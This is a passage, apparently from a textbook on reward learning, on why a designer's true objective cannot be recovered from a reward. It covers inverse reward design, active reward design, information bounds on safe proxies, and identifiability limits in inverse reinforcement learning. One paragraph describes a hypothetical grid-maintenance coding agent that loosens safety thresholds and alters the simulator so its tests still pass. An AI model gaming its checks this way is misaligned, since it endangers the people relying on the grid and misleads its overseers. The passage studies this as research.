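In a simulated road with three kinds of object, six pieces of feedback left a range of possible differences from −0.62 to 1.02. The midpoint was 0.20 and the true difference was 0.39. The midpoint had the right sign, but the feedback didn't guarantee this because the range includes zero. The worst-case error was 0.82, which is larger than the true difference. Choosing the midpoint limits the damage from a wrong guess, but someone who wants to know what the designer rewarded would learn more from the whole range.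 The method chooses a reward for one decision, and a different use of the same data may call for a different reward, so the chosen reward shouldn't be read as an estimate of what the designer wrote.

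## Inferring the designer's objective from the reward

Suppose the learner in the two-state world knows every number in reward A, along with the dynamics and the discount factor. This resolves all the ambiguities in the earlier sections, but the learner still doesn't know why the designer chose those numbers.

### Three designers who would write the same reward

Suppose a third designer wants the robot's battery full, in addition to the one who wants the robot parked on the right and the one who wants it to prop the door open. The charger is on the right and works only while the robot stands still. During training, these three things always happen together, on the one transition for which reward A gives 1. Each designer would score every policy exactly as reward A does, so all three could write reward A and be fully satisfied with the trained robot.

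They would disagree if the room changed. The table shows where each would want the robot.

| Change to the room | Parking designer | Door designer | Charging designer |
|---|---|---|---|
| A stronger spring shuts the door past the robot | right | either side | right |
| Someone moves the charger to the left | right | right | left |
| People start walking through the right-hand spot | left | right | right |

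Reward A still incentivizes staying on the right after every change, although in each case staying there no longer gives one of the designers what they want.

To generalise, let an objective assign a number to each outcome, where an outcome can include doors, batteries and anything else in the world. In the training environment, each policy leads to a distribution of outcomes, so an objective gives each policy $\pi$ an expected score $U(\pi)$. If the designer wanted a reward that ranks policies in the same order as the objective, the objective could be any whose scores rank the training policies as reward A does. There are infinitely many such objectives, because an objective can value anything that accompanies staying on the right during training and can assign any number to outcomes that never occur in training.

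### When the reward only has to work well enough

Few designers check the whole policy ordering. Most would be content if the policy that training is meant to produce were good enough for their purposes. Reward $R$ then serves an objective if every optimal policy $\pi_R$ satisfies

$$\max_\pi U(\pi)-U(\pi_R)\le\delta\left(\max_\pi U(\pi)-\min_\pi U(\pi)\right),$$

where $\delta$ is the share of the achievable range that the designer is willing to lose.

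This relation isn't symmetric, even with $\delta=0$. For example, a guard objective gives −1 whenever the robot leaves the right and 0 otherwise. Moving when left and staying when right is optimal for this objective, so reward A serves it. But a designer with reward A's objective could not safely use the guard objective as a reward, because always staying is also optimal under it and scores only 1 out of a possible 1.5 under A. In the extreme case, any reward serves a designer who is indifferent to everything, but a reward of zero everywhere serves almost no other designer.

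The set of possible objectives grows further if the designer tolerates some loss. In the coordinates that make staying worth zero, the objectives for which reward A's optimal policy is exactly optimal span 63 degrees. If the designer accepts a loss of up to 10 per cent of the range, they span 81 degrees. Some of the added objectives favour different behaviour. For example, a designer who penalises moving right by 0.2 and leaving the right by 1 would prefer that the robot never move. Under this objective, reward A's optimal policy loses only 8 per cent of the range, so the designer might well write A.

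### Why more data leaves the odds unchanged

Some of the remaining objectives are more plausible than others. Let $O_1$ and $O_2$ be two objectives, $R$ the reward and $D$ everything the learner sees in training. Bayes' rule gives

$$\frac{P(O_1\mid R,D)}{P(O_2\mid R,D)}=\frac{P(O_1)}{P(O_2)}\times\frac{P(R\mid O_1)}{P(R\mid O_2)}\times\frac{P(D\mid R,O_1)}{P(D\mid R,O_2)}.$$

The last ratio is 1 because, once the reward is fixed, the training data depend on the reward, the environment and the learner's actions, not on the designer's reasons. If both objectives also make the reward equally likely, the middle ratio is 1 too, so the posterior odds equal the prior odds, however long training runs.

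Suppose that, before seeing the reward, we think there is a 50 per cent chance that the designer cares about parking, 30 per cent for the door and 20 per cent for charging. If the designer would be equally likely to write reward A under each of these objectives, seeing reward A leaves our probabilities unchanged.

A reward can serve two objectives without being equally likely under both, because several rewards may serve an objective and the designer has to pick one. The argument holds only if this choice does not depend on the objective. Suppose the parking and door designers would each write reward A 40 per cent of the time, while the charging designer would write it only 10 per cent of the time and otherwise choose a shaped version that rewards arriving at the charger. Seeing reward A then changes the probabilities to 59 per cent for parking, 35 for the door and 6 for charging. Charging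 has become less likely, but the odds between parking and the door are still 5 to 3. The probabilities change once, when the learner finds out what the reward is, and further training does not change them again.

The number of alternatives matters too. Suppose designers can only choose which one of the four transitions earns 1. Of these four rewards, only A serves a designer with A's objective, so that designer always writes it. An indifferent designer who picks at random writes A a quarter of the time, so seeing A favours the first designer by 4 to 1. A is also the only one of the four that serves the guard objective, so seeing it doesn't change the odds between that objective and A's own, even though the two objectives rank policies differently.

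The designer may also have chosen the training environment, and that choice can be evidence of the objective. Someone who cares about charging might train the robot with a battery that runs down. The last ratio would no longer be 1, because the environment would depend on the objective. A second reward from the same designer, written for a room with the charger on the left and the door on the right, would also be informative, because the charging designer would reward staying on the left and the door designer would not.

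### Rewards written for a limited learner

So far, we have assumed that the learner will find the optimal policy. A designer who expects it to fall short may do better with a reward that is not equivalent to the objective. Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, treated the choice of reward as an optimisation problem of its own, with evolution as the designer and a separate fitness function as the objective. Singh, Lewis and colleagues, in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, write the problem as

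$$r^*=\arg\max_{r}\;\mathbb{E}_{E}\,\mathbb{E}_{h}\left[F(h)\right].$$

Here $E$ is one of the environments the agent may have to live in, $h$ is the agent's lifetime history in $E$ as it learns from reward $r$, and $F$ is the fitness of that history. The best reward depends on both the agent and the fitness function.

In one experiment, Singh and colleagues put food in one corner of a six-by-six grid and water in another. Fitness rose by 1 for every step on which the agent was not hungry, and drinking did not directly raise fitness. But a thirsty agent could not eat, and after drinking, it had a 10 per cent chance on each step of becoming thirsty again. The researchers tried 3,240 rewards on agents that lived for 75,000 steps.

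| State of the agent | Best reward found |
|---|---|
| hungry and thirsty | −0.05 |
| hungry, not thirsty | −0.01 |
| not hungry, thirsty | 1.0 |
| not hungry, not thirsty | 0.5 |

This reward penalises thirst in a hungry agent by 0.04, although thirst is not part of the objective. Every reward that beat the best one based on fitness alone had such a penalty. A perfect planner wouldn't need it, because it would already drink in order to eat, but the penalty helps a slow learner discover that drinking makes eating possible. Someone who took the reward literally would conclude that the designer wanted the agent to drink when hungry but preferred it to be thirsty when fed, since a fed agent gets 1.0 if it is thirsty and 0.5 if it isn't. Singh and colleagues disregard those last two values in their analysis because the agent is so rarely fed.

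The gap can be much larger. In *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness*, Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2010) simulated a bird looking for worms at the ends of three corridors. Whenever it ate a worm, another appeared in a different corridor. The bird could see a worm only when standing on it, and could not remember where it had looked. The designer's objective was the number of worms eaten.

| Agent | Worms eaten per step |
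|---|---|
| plans with the designer's objective as its reward | 0.0000086 |
| acts at random | 0.0060 |
| plans with the best reward found | 0.0745 |
| remembers where it has looked and plans accordingly | 0.1153 |

The best reward gave a weight of 0.147 to eating and 0.989 to taking actions the bird had not taken recently in the same place. Unlike potential shaping, this reward changes which behaviour is best. It keeps the bird exploring forever, which suits a bird with a poor memory. An observer who didn't know about the poor memory would probably think the designer wanted the bird to patrol the corridors.

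In a related experiment, the bird could see the worm but could plan only a limited number of steps ahead. A reward that differed from the designer's objective helped at intermediate depths. It made no difference when the bird didn't plan at all, or when it could plan eight steps ahead, which was enough to reach any worm. Sorg and colleagues conjecture that an unlimited agent never needs a reward that differs from the designer's objective. To work out $P(R\mid O)$, an observer therefore needs to know how capable the designer expected the learner to be. The reward may even change during the agent's lifetime, as it does in the method from *Reward Design via Online Gradient Ascent* (Sorg, Lewis and Singh, 2010).

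### Inverse reward design

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues invert the reward design problem by treating the designer as limited: designers make mistakes and can't foresee every environment. Inverse reward design is the problem of inferring the designer's true objective from the proxy reward and the environment the designer wrote it for. The main assumption is that designers tend to write proxies that lead to good behaviour in training, as judged by their true objective.

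In the formal version, $\phi(\xi)$ lists the features of a trajectory $\xi$, such as how many squares of grass it crosses, and a reward is a weighted sum of these features. The designer's true weights are $w^*$, the proxy's weights are $\tilde w$, and $\tilde M$ is the training environment. The probability of writing the proxy is

$$P(\tilde w\mid w^*,\tilde M)\propto\exp\left(\beta\,\mathbb{E}\left[w^{*\top}\phi(\xi)\mid \xi\sim\pi(\cdot\mid\tilde w,\tilde M)\right]\right),$$

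where $\pi(\cdot\mid\tilde w,\tilde M)$ is the behaviour that the designer expects from an agent trained on the proxy. This is the Boltzmann formula again, with the designer choosing between rewards instead of an agent choosing between actions. For example, suppose a designer with reward A's objective chooses between reward A and a reward that makes always staying optimal. The resulting policies score 1.5 and 1. If the designer expects optimal behaviour, the odds of writing A are $e^{0.5\beta}$ to 1, or about 2.7 to 1 when $\beta=2$ and 148 to 1 when $\beta=10$.

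Let $\tilde\phi$ be the average features of the behaviour that the proxy leads to in training. Bayes' rule then gives

$$P(w\mid\tilde w,\tilde M)\propto\frac{\exp\left(\beta\,w^\top\tilde\phi\right)}{\tilde Z(w)}\,P(w),$$

where $\tilde Z(w)$ adds up the exponential term over all the proxies that the designer could have written. The proxy affects this formula only through $\tilde\phi$. Two proxies that lead to the same training behaviour are therefore the same evidence, and the designer's pick between them can't depend on the objective. Knowing the reward exactly is then worth no more than watching an agent trained on it. One of the approximations that Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use makes this explicit. The agent works out how it would behave under the proxy, pretends that it has seen $\beta$ demonstrations of that behaviour, and applies inverse reinforcement learning to them.

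### Terrain that training never included

Under this formula, the likelihood does not depend on the weight of a feature that is absent from training. In the example from Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, a designer writes a reward for a robot that will cross dirt and grass, and the robot later encounters lava. Since the training environment has no lava, the lava entry in $\tilde\phi$ is zero for every proxy, and the weight on lava drops out of $w^\top\tilde\phi$ and every term in $\tilde Z(w)$. Given the other weights, the posterior for the lava weight therefore equals the prior. If the prior gives even odds that a square of lava is worth −10 or +10, so does the posterior. Those odds can change only if the prior links lava to something in training, for instance by assuming that designers who dislike grass also tend to dislike lava.

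The same reasoning applies to a proxy that includes an explicit weight for lava. A designer who writes −100 for lava when the training environment has none is presumably thinking ahead. The likelihood doesn't depend on this number, because the number doesn't affect training behaviour. This protects the robot from accidental weights, but it also discards information when the weights are deliberate.

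Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested the method on random grid maps called Lavaland. The training maps were 70 per cent dirt and 30 per cent grass, and the test maps were 5 per cent lava, 66.5 per cent dirt and 28.5 per cent grass. They measured how often robots entered lava, comparing those that took the proxy literally with those that used inverse reward design.

In the simplest version, the robot had an indicator for each type of terrain, including lava. In a second version, it had two sensors that always agreed in training, but in the test one classified lava as the target and the other classified it as grass. A reward based on either sensor would have led to the same behaviour in training, so the robot couldn't infer which one the designer meant. In both versions, robots using inverse reward design avoided lava more reliably than robots that took the reward literally.

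A third version replaced the indicators with 50 numerical features whose distribution depended on the terrain. The intended proxy gave a reward of 1 for the target, 0.1 for dirt and −0.2 for grass. When the researchers fitted it directly to 1,000 examples of the three familiar terrains, inverse reward design worked about as well as before. When they instead started by training a classifier to label each square as one of the three terrains, all the methods did much worse, partly because the classifier could mistake lava for the target.

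The inference alone would not have kept the robots off lava. A robot that maximises expected reward values lava at its average reward under the posterior. If that average is zero, it will drive through lava to take a short cut. The robots in the experiment instead sampled several sets of weights from the posterior and planned for the worst of them at each step. A robot that plans this way also avoids good things it hasn't seen before. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a giant pot of gold.

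Planning for the worst case also makes constant shifts matter. Subtracting 10 from every reward in one candidate can make it the worst case everywhere, so that the others no longer affect the plan. The candidates therefore need a common reference point. In preliminary tests, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues got the best results by setting the average reward of the training behaviour to zero for each candidate.

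### Asking the designer to compare rewards

A designer's final proxy reveals at most which training behaviour they like best. In *Active Inverse Reward Design*, Mindermann, Shah and colleagues (2018) get more information by asking the designer to pick the best reward from each of a series of small sets. With 100 candidate rewards, a single choice from the full list carries at most 6.6 bits. Enough pairwise choices could reveal the whole ranking, which carries up to 525 bits. As with demonstrations, much of the extra information is about options that aren't the best.

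One example is a flight-booking assistant. Alice would pay 5 dollars to avoid a stopover and 3 dollars to avoid an overnight flight. She adjusts the reward until the assistant picks the right flight in training, a non-stop one for 7 dollars, and never notices that she has left out overnight flights. Inverse reward design correctly treats this omission as uninformative, but still can't determine what she wants. The active method offers her two rewards. The first would select a 6-dollar overnight flight, and the second an 8-dollar daytime flight. She would take neither flight if the 7-dollar one were available, but by choosing the second reward she reveals that avoiding an overnight flight is worth the higher price to her.

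Mindermann and colleagues tested this with simulated designers, up to a million candidate objectives and 100 new environments per experiment. Even small sets chosen at random outperformed ordinary inverse reward design after as few as five questions, and carefully chosen sets did better still. When the true objective included interactions between features but the method assumed a simple weighted sum, it became confident but performed badly in new environments. The simulated designers also made errors at exactly the rate the method assumed, which can't be expected of real designers.

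If a feature such as lava is absent from the training environment, no reward in the set leads to behaviour that involves it, so the designer's choice among those rewards gives no information about the feature's weight. Mindermann and colleagues suggest actively choosing the environments as well as the rewards shown to the designer.

### Objectives about things the learner never observes

A designer may also care about something, like the door, that is present in training but invisible to the learner. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2022) gives the designer a separate stream of observations, which may include more than the learner's. The designer's goal is a preference over histories of those observations, and it reaches the learner only through the resulting rewards.

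They prove that a reward can express such a preference exactly when the preference satisfies von Neumann and Morgenstern's four axioms and a fifth about time. The fifth requires that adding the same first step before two possible futures multiplies the strength of the preference between them by a factor that depends only on that step. This factor acts as the discount. The reward is then unique up to a positive scale factor.

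That result derives a reward on the designer's observations from the designer's preferences. It seems to leave almost no ambiguity, but it assumes that we know how the designer ranks all conceivable histories, including those with the door shut and the robot in place. The learner cannot observe those rankings or the door. It receives numbers that it can associate only with its own positions and actions.

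Sometimes the hidden part of the world affects the reward. Suppose the door designer connects the reward to a sensor on the door, and the door slips past the robot on one step in ten. When the learner stays on the right, it receives 1 on 90 per cent of the steps and 0 on the rest, whereas a parking designer's reward would be 1 every time. The learner can infer that something besides its own position affects the reward, but only if the door slips during training. Even then, it can't tell whether this is a door, a light or a random number generator.

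The designer's reasons for having an objective can be even harder to infer. One person may want the door open because a manager asked for it, and another because visitors keep complaining. If both would write the same reward in every room, the likelihood ratio is 1 each time, so seeing more rewards cannot change the odds between these motives. If the motives would lead to different rewards in some situation, for example if the manager wants the door shut in winter, a reward written for that situation can help to distinguish them. Otherwise the evidence has to come from outside the rewards, such as what the designer has said.

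### How much a safe reward has to convey

It might not matter that many objectives remain if the learner's behaviour is acceptable under all of them. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, ask how much information about the true objective a proxy must carry for this to hold when the agent is very capable. In their model, the agent knows its environment and chooses the policy that maximises a proxy based only on outcomes. If the designer conveys the objective in a message of $k$ bits, the proxy contains at most $k$ bits of information about it.

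They compare two kinds of ignorance. A policy chosen without any information about the environment or the objective, such as that of an untrained robot that falls over, does little harm. A capable agent that maximises a reward unrelated to the objective may rearrange the world in ways that nobody wants. Let $\epsilon$ be the average value of the second case to the designer plus half its standard deviation, and let $V^\dagger$ be a safety threshold between this and the value of the harmless policy. If performance is at least $V^\dagger$, the information $I$ in the proxy satisfies

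$$I\ge\frac{1}{p}\left[V^\dagger\log_2\frac{V^\dagger}{\epsilon}+(1-V^\dagger)\log_2\frac{1-V^\dagger}{1-\epsilon}\right].$$

Here $p$ is the attainability of the most attainable outcome, where an outcome's attainability is the highest probability with which the agent could bring it about, averaged over possible environments. The bracketed term grows as safe outcomes become rarer. The factor $1/p$ appears because the designer doesn't know which outcomes will be possible, so the proxy has to identify enough safe ones for at least one to be available.

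With $V^\dagger=0.5$ and $\epsilon=0.01$, the bracket is 2.3 bits. If even the most attainable outcome has a one-in-a-million chance, the proxy needs at least 2.3 million bits, or about 290 kilobytes. That is a lot to write by hand but far less than the data companies use to train reward models. Marklund and colleagues expect the real requirement to be prohibitive, and suggest terabytes for a single outcome, multiplied by millions or billions of outcomes. With $V^\dagger$ still at 0.5, $\epsilon$ would have to be about $2^{-1.6\times10^{13}}$ for the bracket alone to reach a terabyte. The theorem shows how the requirement grows, but whether it is prohibitive depends on quantities that nobody has measured.

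The theorem also assumes that the values of different outcomes are independent, so learning that one is good reveals nothing about any other. The lava problem therefore applies to every outcome. People's preferences are more regular than that. A designer who dislikes one blackout, for example, presumably dislikes others. A second theorem allows outcomes in the same group to share a value, and uses the attainability of each group instead of each outcome. This can lower the requirement considerably if some groups are easy to reach. Marklund and colleagues argue that it often won't, because similar outcomes tend to be possible or impossible together.

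Their main example is a coding agent that maintains the software of an energy grid. Its proxy reward is based on the number of power cuts and whether the code passes simulation tests. Most power cuts are protective shutdowns, so a capable agent could reduce their number by loosening the safety thresholds that trigger them, and alter the simulator so that the tests still pass. An agent that couldn't find these strategies might do useful work under the same proxy.

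Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *The Principal-Agent Alignment Problem in Artificial Intelligence*, concludes that optimising a fixed proxy can lead to arbitrarily large losses if the proxy leaves out some of the things a person cares about and those things compete for resources with the ones it includes. The thesis proposes updating the incentives over time or limiting the agent's impact.

Marklund and colleagues also prove that limiting optimisation can make even a very uninformative proxy useful. They penalise the agent for departing from a set of harmless starting policies, and assume that some of those policies are better than others in the true environment. Then, for any positive number of bits, there is a proxy with no more than that much information and a penalty strong enough for the agent to do better than the starting policies on average. The theorem doesn't tell the designer how strong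 the penalty should be. Choosing it well requires some idea of how far the agent can move from familiar behaviour before the objectives that the reward leaves open diverge.

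## Allowing for a designer whose reasoning is unknown

Every inference so far has relied on a known rule linking what someone wants to what they do. Optimal agents take the best action, Boltzmann-rational agents usually take it, and inverse reward design assumes that designers tend to write rewards that work well in training. Real people follow no such rule. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a student who starts a paper a month before the deadline, expects it to take two weeks, and misses the deadline. The student may have wanted to finish earlier and underestimated the work, or wanted to finish even later and overestimated it. Most people would choose the first explanation because they know people tend to underestimate such tasks, but a model of random mistakes doesn't contain this knowledge.

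### Splitting behaviour into a planner and a reward

*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) describes a person by two unknowns, a reward function $R$ and a planner $p$. The reward function represents what the person wants. The planner turns any reward function into a policy, and it contains all the person's skill, biases and mistakes. A pair $(p,R)$ fits an observed policy $\pi$ if $p(R)=\pi$.

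Armstrong and Mindermann prove that for every policy and every reward function, some planner connects the two. The proof takes one line: choose the planner that outputs $\pi$ whatever reward it receives. Behaviour alone therefore rules out no reward at all, even for an observer who knows the whole policy. In the two-state world, all of these pairs produce the policy of moving when left and staying when right:

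| Planner | Reward |
|---|---|
| maximises the return | A |
| minimises the return | the negative of A |
| takes the action with the highest immediate reward | the arrival reward |
| takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | the negative of the arrival reward |
| ignores the reward and follows this policy | zero, or any other |

Observing behaviour in more environments doesn't help, because an agent that maximises A and one that minimises the negative of A behave identically under all dynamics and discount factors. Amin and Singh could use experiments to identify the reward up to a scale and a constant only because they assumed an optimal agent.

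Someone acting on the person's behalf could therefore do great harm. Armstrong and Mindermann apply a theorem by Tom Everitt and colleagues that, for any policy a helper chooses, some reward makes its regret at least half of the largest regret possible. In the two-state world, suppose the process starts on the right and each reward is between −1 and 1. The largest possible regret is 4, the difference between earning 1 and −1 at every step. Any deterministic policy could have this much regret, because the person might value each of its actions at −1 and the alternatives at 1. Choosing each action with equal probability limits the regret to 2.5.

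### Why a preference for simplicity doesn't solve the problem

A planner that ignores its reward seems a contrived explanation, and scientists usually reject contrived explanations in favour of simple ones. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, $K$, the length in bits of the shortest program that outputs a description of an object. A simplicity prior halves an explanation's probability for each extra bit.

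Take any pair $(p,R)$ that fits the policy. A short program can apply $p$ to $R$ and obtain $\pi$, so the policy is at most slightly more complex than the pair. Another short program can turn $\pi$ into the planner $p_\pi$, which ignores its reward and outputs $\pi$. If $c_1$ and $c_2$ are the lengths of these programs, then

$$K(p_\pi,0)\le K(\pi)+c_2\le K(p,R)+c_1+c_2.$$

This is true of every pair that fits, including the simplest, so the explanation that the person wants nothing and just acts this way is at most a few bits more complex than the simplest one. The same reasoning applies to the two planners that use only immediate rewards, because a short program can also turn $\pi$ into a reward of 1 for following $\pi$ and 0 for anything else.

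Another program reverses both the planner and the reward, turning a maximiser of $R$ into a minimiser of $-R$. Running it again restores the original pair, so the complexities of the two pairs differ by at most the length of this program. If the program is five bits long, simplicity can favour one pair by at most 32 to 1, and observing more behaviour will not change those odds.

Armstrong and Mindermann prove these steps for any programming language in which the programs are short. They need this condition because somebody could invent a language in which the symbol 0 stands for the true pair. For the final step, they only conjecture that the pair people would consider reasonable is much more complex than the simplest one. If the reasonable pair were 100 bits longer, a simplicity prior would favour the simplest pair by $2^{100}$ to 1.

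They give several reasons for the conjecture. A reasonable pair has to specify the size of every bias and explain, for example, why an irrelevant number influences what people will pay for chocolate more than for wine. It also has to settle questions people disagree about, such as which choices are rational in a well-known puzzle about gambles. And despite a long search, nobody has found a simple procedure for extracting preferences from behaviour.

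These reasons show that the reasonable pair is complex, but not that it is more complex than the alternatives. A person's behaviour is complex too, and the shortest program that reproduces it might work by representing the person's actual aims and habits. The reasonable pair would then be among the simplest. The argument also seems to imply that physicists couldn't find useful laws, because a "law" that just lists everything that happens would also explain the history of the universe, yet they do find them. The conjecture is plausible but unproven. Even if it is false, the proven steps show that the empty explanation and the reversed pair are only a few bits more complex than the reasonable pair.

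Other measures of simplicity have similar problems. Limiting only the reward's complexity favours the zero reward, and limiting only the planner's complexity favours a planner that uses only immediate rewards. Requiring the reward and planner to be about equally complex allows an explanation that uses one degenerate pair in half the states and another in the rest. Armstrong and Mindermann also show that penalising long running times doesn't exclude the planner that ignores its reward, because that planner runs about as fast as the policy.

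### The designer as the agent under observation

Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem concerns agents that act in an environment. Applying it to a designer, whose observed behaviour is writing a reward, is an inference that goes beyond their paper. Let a design rule $D$ turn any objective $O$ into a reward, so that a designer who writes reward $R$ is a pair $(D,O)$ with $D(O)=R$. The proof still works because it requires only that some function produces the observed behaviour. One designer who writes reward A may want the robot to stay on the right and have specified this correctly. Another may want the robot to keep away from the right and have made a sign error. A third may have copied the reward from a tutorial, in which case it is no evidence of what they want.

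The probability of a reward given an objective, which the previous section used to compare objectives, is an average over design rules:

$$P(R\mid O)=\sum_D P(D)\,P(R\mid O,D).$$

Suppose a designer is equally likely to have A or its negative as an objective, and 5 per cent of designers reverse the sign by mistake. The odds are then 19 to 1 that a designer who writes reward A wants A. But the 5 per cent can't be estimated from rewards alone. If 90 per cent of designers want A and 5 per cent make the mistake, 86 per cent write A, the same share as if 10 per cent wanted A and 95 per cent made the mistake. Collecting rewards from more designers would therefore never distinguish these two populations.

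If a designer keeps the reward after seeing how the trained robot behaves, that is evidence that the designer approves of the behaviour and that the reward has no sign error. But this inference requires another assumption about the design rule, that designers generally correct results they dislike.

The simplicity argument probably applies here too. Reward A is four numbers, and the shortest explanation may be that the designer would write those numbers regardless of what they want. Any explanation that involves doors or chargers has to be longer.

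### Errors in the behavioural model that do no harm

Observers usually know something about how people choose, so a more common problem is a behavioural model that is only approximately right. Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe this case with two functions from rewards to policies. The demonstrator acts according to $g$, but the observer believes in $f$. With unlimited data, the observer settles on some reward $R_h$ that satisfies

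$$f(R_h)=g(R^*),$$

where $R^*$ is the true reward. The error is harmless if $R_h$ is always close enough to $R^*$ for the observer's purpose.

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, give an exact condition for models that determine the policy ordering when they are correct, as the Boltzmann-rational and entropy-maximising models do. The inferred reward is always within a distance $\varepsilon$ of the truth if and only if some change of reward $t$ satisfies

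$$g(R)=f(t(R))\quad\text{and}\quad d(R,t(R))\le\varepsilon\quad\text{for every } R.$$

The demonstrator must always behave as the observer's model would predict for some nearby reward. The earlier paper works out what this condition allows when the observer needs the optimal policies or the policy ordering to be exactly right.

| Observer's model | Errors that preserve the optimal policies | Errors that preserve the policy ordering |
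|---|---|---|
| Boltzmann-rational | any, if the agent sometimes takes every action and takes the best ones most often | a wrong value of $\beta$ |
| Entropy-maximising | a wrong weight on randomness, and others with no simple description | a wrong weight on randomness |
| Optimal | none | none |

A wrong value of $\beta$ changes only the scale of the inferred reward, as it does with noisy comparisons, so the policy ordering stays correct.

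An observer who mistakes an entropy-maximising agent for a Boltzmann-rational one can even get the optimal choice wrong. Suppose one corridor leads to a room with a single door worth 2, and another leads to a room with ten doors worth 0 each. The episode ends when the agent goes through a door. With a discount factor of 0.5 and a weight of 1 on entropy, the agent chooses the second corridor 54 per cent of the time because it values having ten options. An observer who assumes Boltzmann-rationality will wrongly conclude that the second corridor is better.

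The optimality model tolerates no errors because rewards with the same optimal actions produce the same data. If the demonstrator's actions differ from those the model predicts for the true reward, the observer must infer a reward with different optimal actions.

### Why small errors can do great damage

In 2022 Skalse and Abate presumed that a slightly wrong discount factor would lead to a slightly wrong reward. Their later paper proves that this isn't guaranteed. If a model is insensitive to potential shaping, then for any error in the discount factor, however small, the STARC distance between the inferred reward and the true one can be 0.5 or arbitrarily close to 0.5. For comparison, rewards A and C are 0.54 apart in the standard version of this distance. The result requires only that the agent's actions have some effect on where it goes. The same is true of an error in the transition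 dynamics if the model is insensitive to next-state redistribution. All the standard models are insensitive to both potential shaping and next-state redistribution.

Reward D from the previous comparison of discount factors shows how this happens. It is a shaped version of A that produces the same behaviour as A at a discount factor of 0.5 but has the opposite optimal policy at 0.9. Suppose an entropy-maximising agent discounts by 0.5, but an observer believes the factor is 0.9. The observer infers the same reward from the agent's behaviour whether the true reward is A or D. At 0.9, with staying levelled to zero, the inferred reward is a distance of 0.01 from A and 0.997 from D, so it is nearly perfect if the true reward is A and almost exactly backwards if it is D.

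The 0.5 in the theorem comes from the same construction. If two possible true rewards are at the maximum distance of 1 from each other and lead to the same inference, the inferred reward must be at least 0.5 from one of them.

Skalse and Abate illustrate wrong dynamics with a slippery grid. An agent that tries to go right moves straight right, up and right, or down and right, with equal chances. Suppose one reward gives 1 for each of these results, while another gives −1 for the straight move and 2 for each diagonal. Both average 1, so the agent behaves identically under them. An observer who believes the grid isn't slippery expects only straight moves, and so can't tell whether going right earns 1 or −1.

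An observer who has the right discount factor and dynamics can also go wrong if the estimated policy is slightly off. A Boltzmann-rational agent with $\beta=1$ leaves the right 49.6 per cent of the time when its reward is A multiplied by 0.01, and 50.2 per cent of the time when its reward is A multiplied by −0.01. These two rewards rank policies in opposite orders, but telling them apart would take tens of thousands of observations. Skalse and Abate prove that every model in which behaviour changes continuously with the reward has this weakness. Assuming that all rewards have the same overall size doesn't help, because a large shaping term can make up that size without affecting behaviour.

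These are worst-case results, and a single pair of rewards is enough to establish them. As with transfer to a new environment, knowing that the designer used small rewards gives some protection against small errors in the discount factor or dynamics. Skalse and Abate note that the result for discount factors does not apply if only one transition ever has a nonzero reward. Such restrictions help only if the true reward satisfies them. Chan and colleagues, whom Skalse cites, found in experiments in 2021 that wrong behavioural models can cause large errors but that improving the models reduces them.

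An observer can also be wrong about the options a person had. Skalse and Abate cite work by Rachel Freedman and colleagues showing that this mistake is sometimes catastrophic. The risk clearly applies to designers. If the software lets a designer reward only positions, the lack of a reward for charging isn't evidence that the designer doesn't care about charging.

### Assumptions about what counts as a mistake

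Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that an observer needs normative assumptions, which are assumptions about preferences or rationality that observation can't supply. For example, the observer could assume that people usually do better than chance at getting what they want. This assumption rules out the planner that minimises $-R$, but not a person who plans well in most situations and acts from habit in the rest, so the observer still has to decide which actions are habits.

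*Learning human preferences* (Armstrong, 2020) describes an optimistic scenario in which a few labelled examples of biases and preferences would teach an algorithm roughly what the categories mean. The algorithm could then learn the details from psychology papers, encyclopaedias and fiction. This assumes that the categories are distinct enough to learn from examples, and in the pessimistic scenario they are not. Paying more for chocolate after seeing a large number is formally much like paying more for chocolate that tastes better, yet people call the first a bias and the second a preference. The algorithm might also treat a psychology paper as more human behaviour to predict, because psychologists write for readers who already know what a preference is.

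People interpret each other despite the theorem, and their interpretations often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people share assumptions they did not learn from observation. With these assumptions, a colleague who reads reward A will think of parking long before thinking of a designer who hates the right-hand side and made a sign error. The colleague assumes that the designer thinks in a similar way, which is less safe across cultures. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a 1984 study in which Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways. Giving a machine this ability is also difficult, because identifying the part of human thinking that interprets other people requires some of the same assumptions.

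A known bias can help an observer infer a person's preferences. *Human irrationality* (2021) gives an example with two possible rewards near a hole. A rational person stays away from the hole whichever reward is larger, so their behaviour reveals nothing about the rewards. An optimist takes the risk and heads for the larger one, so an observer who knows the person is an optimist can tell which reward they prefer.

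### Learning the planner from data

Shah and colleagues tried to learn the planner instead of assuming it. They simulated twelve kinds of demonstrator in random 14-by-14 grids, including optimal, short-sighted and overconfident ones, with and without noise. They trained a neural network planner to reproduce the demonstrators' policies, then searched for the rewards that best explained the behaviour. They scored each inferred reward by how much of the maximum true reward an agent would earn by acting optimally for the inferred one.

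One method first used 7,000 tasks with known rewards to learn how a demonstrator plans. Another had no known rewards. It assumed that demonstrators are close to optimal, so it started from a network that imitated an optimal agent. Both methods assumed that a demonstrator plans the same way in every task.

| Planner | Average share of the maximum reward |
|---|---|
| Assumed optimal | 67% |
| Assumed Boltzmann-rational | 80% |
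| Learned from tasks with known rewards | 90% |
| Learned from an optimal starting point | 86% |
| Learned from a random starting point | 3% |

The last row fits the theorem, since without known rewards or an assumption of near-optimality, nothing favours the true reward over its negative. Yet this version predicted actions best. With an optimal demonstrator, it predicted 72 per cent of the actions in new grids, compared with 64 per cent for the version that started from an optimal planner. Accurate prediction therefore does not indicate that the inferred reward is right.

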